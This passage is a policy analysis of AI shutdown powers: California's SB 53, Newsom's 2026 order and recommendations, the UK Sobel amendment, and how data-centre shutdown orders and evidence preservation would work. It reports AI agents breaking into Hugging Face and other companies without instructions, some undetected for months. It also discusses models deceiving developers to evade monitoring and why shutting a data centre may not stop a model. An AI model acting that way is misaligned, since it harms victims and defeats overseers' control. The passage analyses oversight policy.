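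Under SB 53, the largest developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report on how they apply it, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law also protects employees who report certain dangers. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent threat, they must tell law enforcement within 24 hours, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly (2025).

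A July 2025 draft came closer to requiring a kill switch. Developers would have had to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control, but according to a California State Assembly analysis, they would not have needed to have that ability. The draft also required yearly outside audits. Legislators removed the audits before passing the bill, and the final law contains no shutdown duty.

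The law defines an incident narrowly. A developer's loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring counts only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke the deception, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody was hurt, so OpenAI could reasonably have argued that it had nothing to report.

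### Newsom's order and the November recommendations

On 18 September 2026, Newsom signed executive order N-9-26. It cites agents that had hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. The order put no new duties on AI companies. It gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to advise on whether the state could and should:

- have independent verification organisations work inside the largest developers, as METR now does at Anthropic
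- have such organisations check the safety documents that developers already file
- require a kill switch, with regular outside checks that it works
- widen the definition of an incident to include the recent losses of control

Five days later, Newsom named Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich as outside experts to advise the agency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026). Two of the four had worked on technology in the White House, and Reich had advised the US government's AI safety institute.

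Newsom published the recommendations on 18 November. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises them as state safety standards for all AI developers, independent testing from training onwards, and authority for the state to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors. The recommendations go well beyond SB 1047, which would have required a company to be able to stop its model but would not have let an official order a shutdown.

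Developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down, according to *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a CalMatters article republished by Lost Coast Outpost. Requiring a demonstration is more useful than requiring the ability only on paper, and it might have revealed the forgotten versions that prolonged OpenAI's shutdown in July.

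The state's own shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. This condition makes political abuse harder, because a company can avoid an order by acting first. The power might have applied in the Fable 5 dispute, in which Anthropic resisted officials' request to withdraw the model. It would not have applied to the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI could not refuse to stop an attack it had not noticed.

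Faster reporting would have helped more in the Medicare case. The recommendations would shorten the 15-day reporting deadline to 48 hours and cover more kinds of incident. Under them, OpenAI would have had to report the break-in by about 14 August, almost four weeks before it emailed Services Australia. California's emergency office would still have had to pass the warning on to Australia, where the flawed system was.

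The recommendations are also meant to make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine. At a state Senate hearing in October, Rif Saurous of METR said that evaluators felt "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the work would continue. The state would license auditors, could revoke their licences, and would consider assigning auditors to companies. Independence is important if an auditor has to certify that a kill switch works, because a failed test could delay a profitable release.

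None of this is legally binding yet. California legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Newsom leaves office in January. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with legislators to put "real shutdown authority into law". A bill would have to settle which official can order a shutdown, when the order lapses and who can challenge it. The federal FRONTIER Act, as introduced, could override the resulting state law.

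### The British amendment

The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates the rules that protect essential services such as hospitals and energy networks from cyber-attacks, and brings larger data centres under the communications regulator, Ofcom. In a debate two weeks before the vote on the Bill, the Labour MP Alex Sobel complained that there was "no big red button to shut down a data centre" that endangered the country (Parallel Parliament, *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate*, 2026). His amendment to the Bill, which MPs from several parties supported, was meant to provide a way to do this.

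The text, in UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), would have allowed regulations giving the Secretary of State the power to order the shutdown of a data centre or of AI systems in it. The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that:

1. something had compromised the security or operation of an important computer network
2. an AI system in a data centre had caused or contributed to this
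3. the compromise carried a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption of essential services or severe harm to human life

The minister could have acted before a catastrophe, but only once a network had been compromised. Sobel told MPs that the power would also cover cases where there was enough evidence that things *would* go wrong, but his text did not go that far.

The amendment is also restricted to AI systems available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to providers of essential services. It would not cover a gang running a stolen model for its own use in rented space in a British data centre. Nor would it cover a model that a company was still developing, although Sobel named the development of superintelligent AI as one of the two threats he had in mind. Removing the restriction would have brought both cases within the amendment.

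Several of the amendment's safeguards address weaknesses in the federal US bill. The minister would have had to explain an order to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate in both Houses. Data centres would have had to practise carrying out orders and have secure channels for receiving them, which would have made a forged order less likely to succeed. Before a data centre reopened, its operator would have had to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another.

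Failing to meet these requirements would have been a crime. If the minister suspected such an offence, officials could have closed the premises or turned off systems themselves. The company could then have applied to the High Court, which could have cancelled the measures or ordered compensation. The draft allowed this application only against the enforcement measures, not against the original shutdown order, which the company could presumably have challenged through ordinary judicial review.

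### The government's reply

MPs debated the amendment on 16 June 2026, four days after the US government's order took Fable 5 offline. Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible, said the Bill already let ministers direct an organisation it covered if a compromise of its systems, or the threat of one, endangered national security. He said they could tell the organisation to "cease using and isolate an AI model" (Hansard, 2026).

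Narayan's power is broader than Sobel's in one respect, because a threat is enough to trigger it. But it applies to the organisation whose systems are in danger, so it would suit a hospital whose AI software had a dangerous fault. If a model in a London data centre were attacking that hospital, telling the hospital to stop using AI would not end the attack. Ministers would have to give the order to the data centre, and it isn't clear that they could, because the data centre's own systems might be working perfectly.

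The wording may also be unclear about what a direction can require. In committee in February, the Liberal Democrat MP David Chadwick proposed adding an explicit power to order an organisation to remove or disable software (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 43*, 2026). Narayan evidently thinks the existing powers are wide enough, but an organisation that disagreed could dispute this in court during an emergency.

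MPs did not vote on Sobel's amendment. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists the three amendments they did vote on, all of which failed, and notes that the Bill then passed its final stage in the Commons. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) shows that members of the House of Lords were still proposing changes to the Bill in late August.

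In September, Sobel presented a separate bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI. The law firm Pinsent Masons says that the campaign group ControlAI wrote the bill, and that bills from individual MPs rarely become law. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reports that the government will not support the ban but has left open the possibility of narrower measures against national security risks.

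### Giving the order to a data centre

An AI company can stop a single account or model. A data centre operator usually has much cruder options. Many operators only rent out space, power and cooling to customers who bring their own servers and decide what runs on them. These operators can disconnect a customer's equipment or shut down the building, but may not know which model is running. A cloud company knows more because it owns the servers, but encryption can hide a customer's work from it too.

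The regulator may not know either. Under the British Bill, data centres must give it key details such as names and addresses, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 13* (2026). A minister could use that list to locate the data centres but would still have to identify the right one. Sobel's text refers to AI systems "used or deployed by a data centre", but the centre's customers normally deploy them.

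Shutting down a whole building would also cut off customers who had nothing to do with the incident, many of whom could be public bodies. In the June debate, Victoria Collins, the Liberal Democrats' technology spokesperson, said that about 55% of central government organisations had more than 60% of their systems in the cloud, mostly with two American companies (transcript in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). Keeping backups in a second location is good practice, but not all cloud customers do it.

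A cyber-attack on Redcar and Cleveland council in 2020 left around 135,000 residents without online public services and cost more than £10 million. A government order to close the wrong data centre could do similar damage.

Closing a data centre might also fail to stop an AI service. Large AI companies run the same model in many data centres across several countries, and their software automatically sends requests to whichever has spare capacity. If a minister closed a data centre in London, British users might get their answers from Ireland or Virginia and notice only a short delay. To prevent this, the government would also have to block the service, as Italy and Malaysia tried to do, or persuade the company to withdraw it.

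A shutdown order to an AI company covers all the servers it controls, in any country. British hospitals lost access to Fable 5 this way after the US government sent the company a single letter. California could try something similar with companies based there. The British government has much less power over an American company that would rather lose the British market than obey.

A data centre order is most useful when nobody responsible for the model can or will stop it. If thieves run stolen weights on rented chips in Slough, an order to the original developer achieves nothing, but the data centre operator can disconnect the machines within minutes. The same applies if a foreign developer ignores British officials. Britain would be wise to have such a power, though Sobel's amendment as drafted would not have covered the thieves. The operator should disconnect a single customer where that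 is enough, and shut down the whole data centre only if it isn't.

### What investigators would have afterwards

The choice of target also decides whose records investigators can reach first.

| Who stops the AI | What keeps running | Records it may have |
|---|---|---|
| The AI company | Stolen and downloaded copies | Prompts, answers, tool actions and account details |
| The data centre operator | The same model in other buildings | The customer's identity, payments, power use and network traffic |
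| An organisation using the model | Everyone else's use | Its own prompts and system logs |

A data centre's records could show that a rented server had connected to a hospital at 3 am and who was paying for the server, which would be very helpful for finding a thief. The records would rarely show what the person had asked the model to do, or why an agent had broken into something without instructions. Investigators need the AI company's records or the customer's servers to find that out.

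Cutting a computer's power can destroy some of this evidence. The computer loses the contents of its working memory, which may include an agent's current task and the keys to encrypted files. Investigators therefore often prefer to disconnect a machine from the network and leave it switched on. Sobel's amendment does not require this or any other step to preserve evidence. The practice exercises it proposes would be a good time to rehearse disconnecting machines without switching them off.

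The amendment is right to require an inquiry before reopening, but it would give the job to the wrong organisation. The data centre's operator would have to report on the incident and prevent another, although it probably didn't build the model and may know little about it. If the developer was abroad and uncooperative, the operator could do little more than promise not to host that customer again. The rule also applies to reopening the whole data centre, so a shop or charity renting servers there could be offline until investigators understood someone else's AI model.

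The Bill itself requires the organisations it covers to send a first notice of a cyber incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. Written evidence to the UK Parliament objected that neither had to go to the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. Another amendment would have required technical details of AI-related incidents to reach the institute within 72 hours, but it did not come to a vote either. The institute may therefore find it harder to spot a pattern across several attacks.

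California's existing law requires developers to report incidents to officials but not to keep prompts and answers. Developers must keep the unredacted versions of their published safety documents for five years, but an investigator can compare a company's promises with its conduct only if some record of the conduct also survives. The vetoed SB 1047 would have preserved more evidence by requiring developers to keep their safety test results for as long as a model was available plus five years, and large data centres to log their customers' connections.

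The proposed 48-hour deadline would partly make up for this. In the earlier example, a company deletes records after 30 days and notices a problem on day 40, and a preservation order on day 55 saves only records from day 25 onwards. If the company reported the problem on day 42 and officials ordered preservation the same day, records from day 12 onwards would survive, adding 13 days of evidence. Officials would need to act that quickly and have the power to order preservation without shutting the model down.

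The California Legislature exempted incident reports and companies' assessments of their internal risks from the state's public records law. Like the exemption in the AI Kill Switch Act, this one would make it hard for outsiders to judge how officials had reacted to a warning.

A California lawsuit may reveal more about the Hugging Face breach than any of these reporting rules. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' cyber-attacks in the week Newsom published the recommendations. OpenAI now has to preserve relevant evidence, and the state can ask for internal messages and system logs. Those could show why staff let the tests continue after the alert on 27 June, though they may take years to come out.
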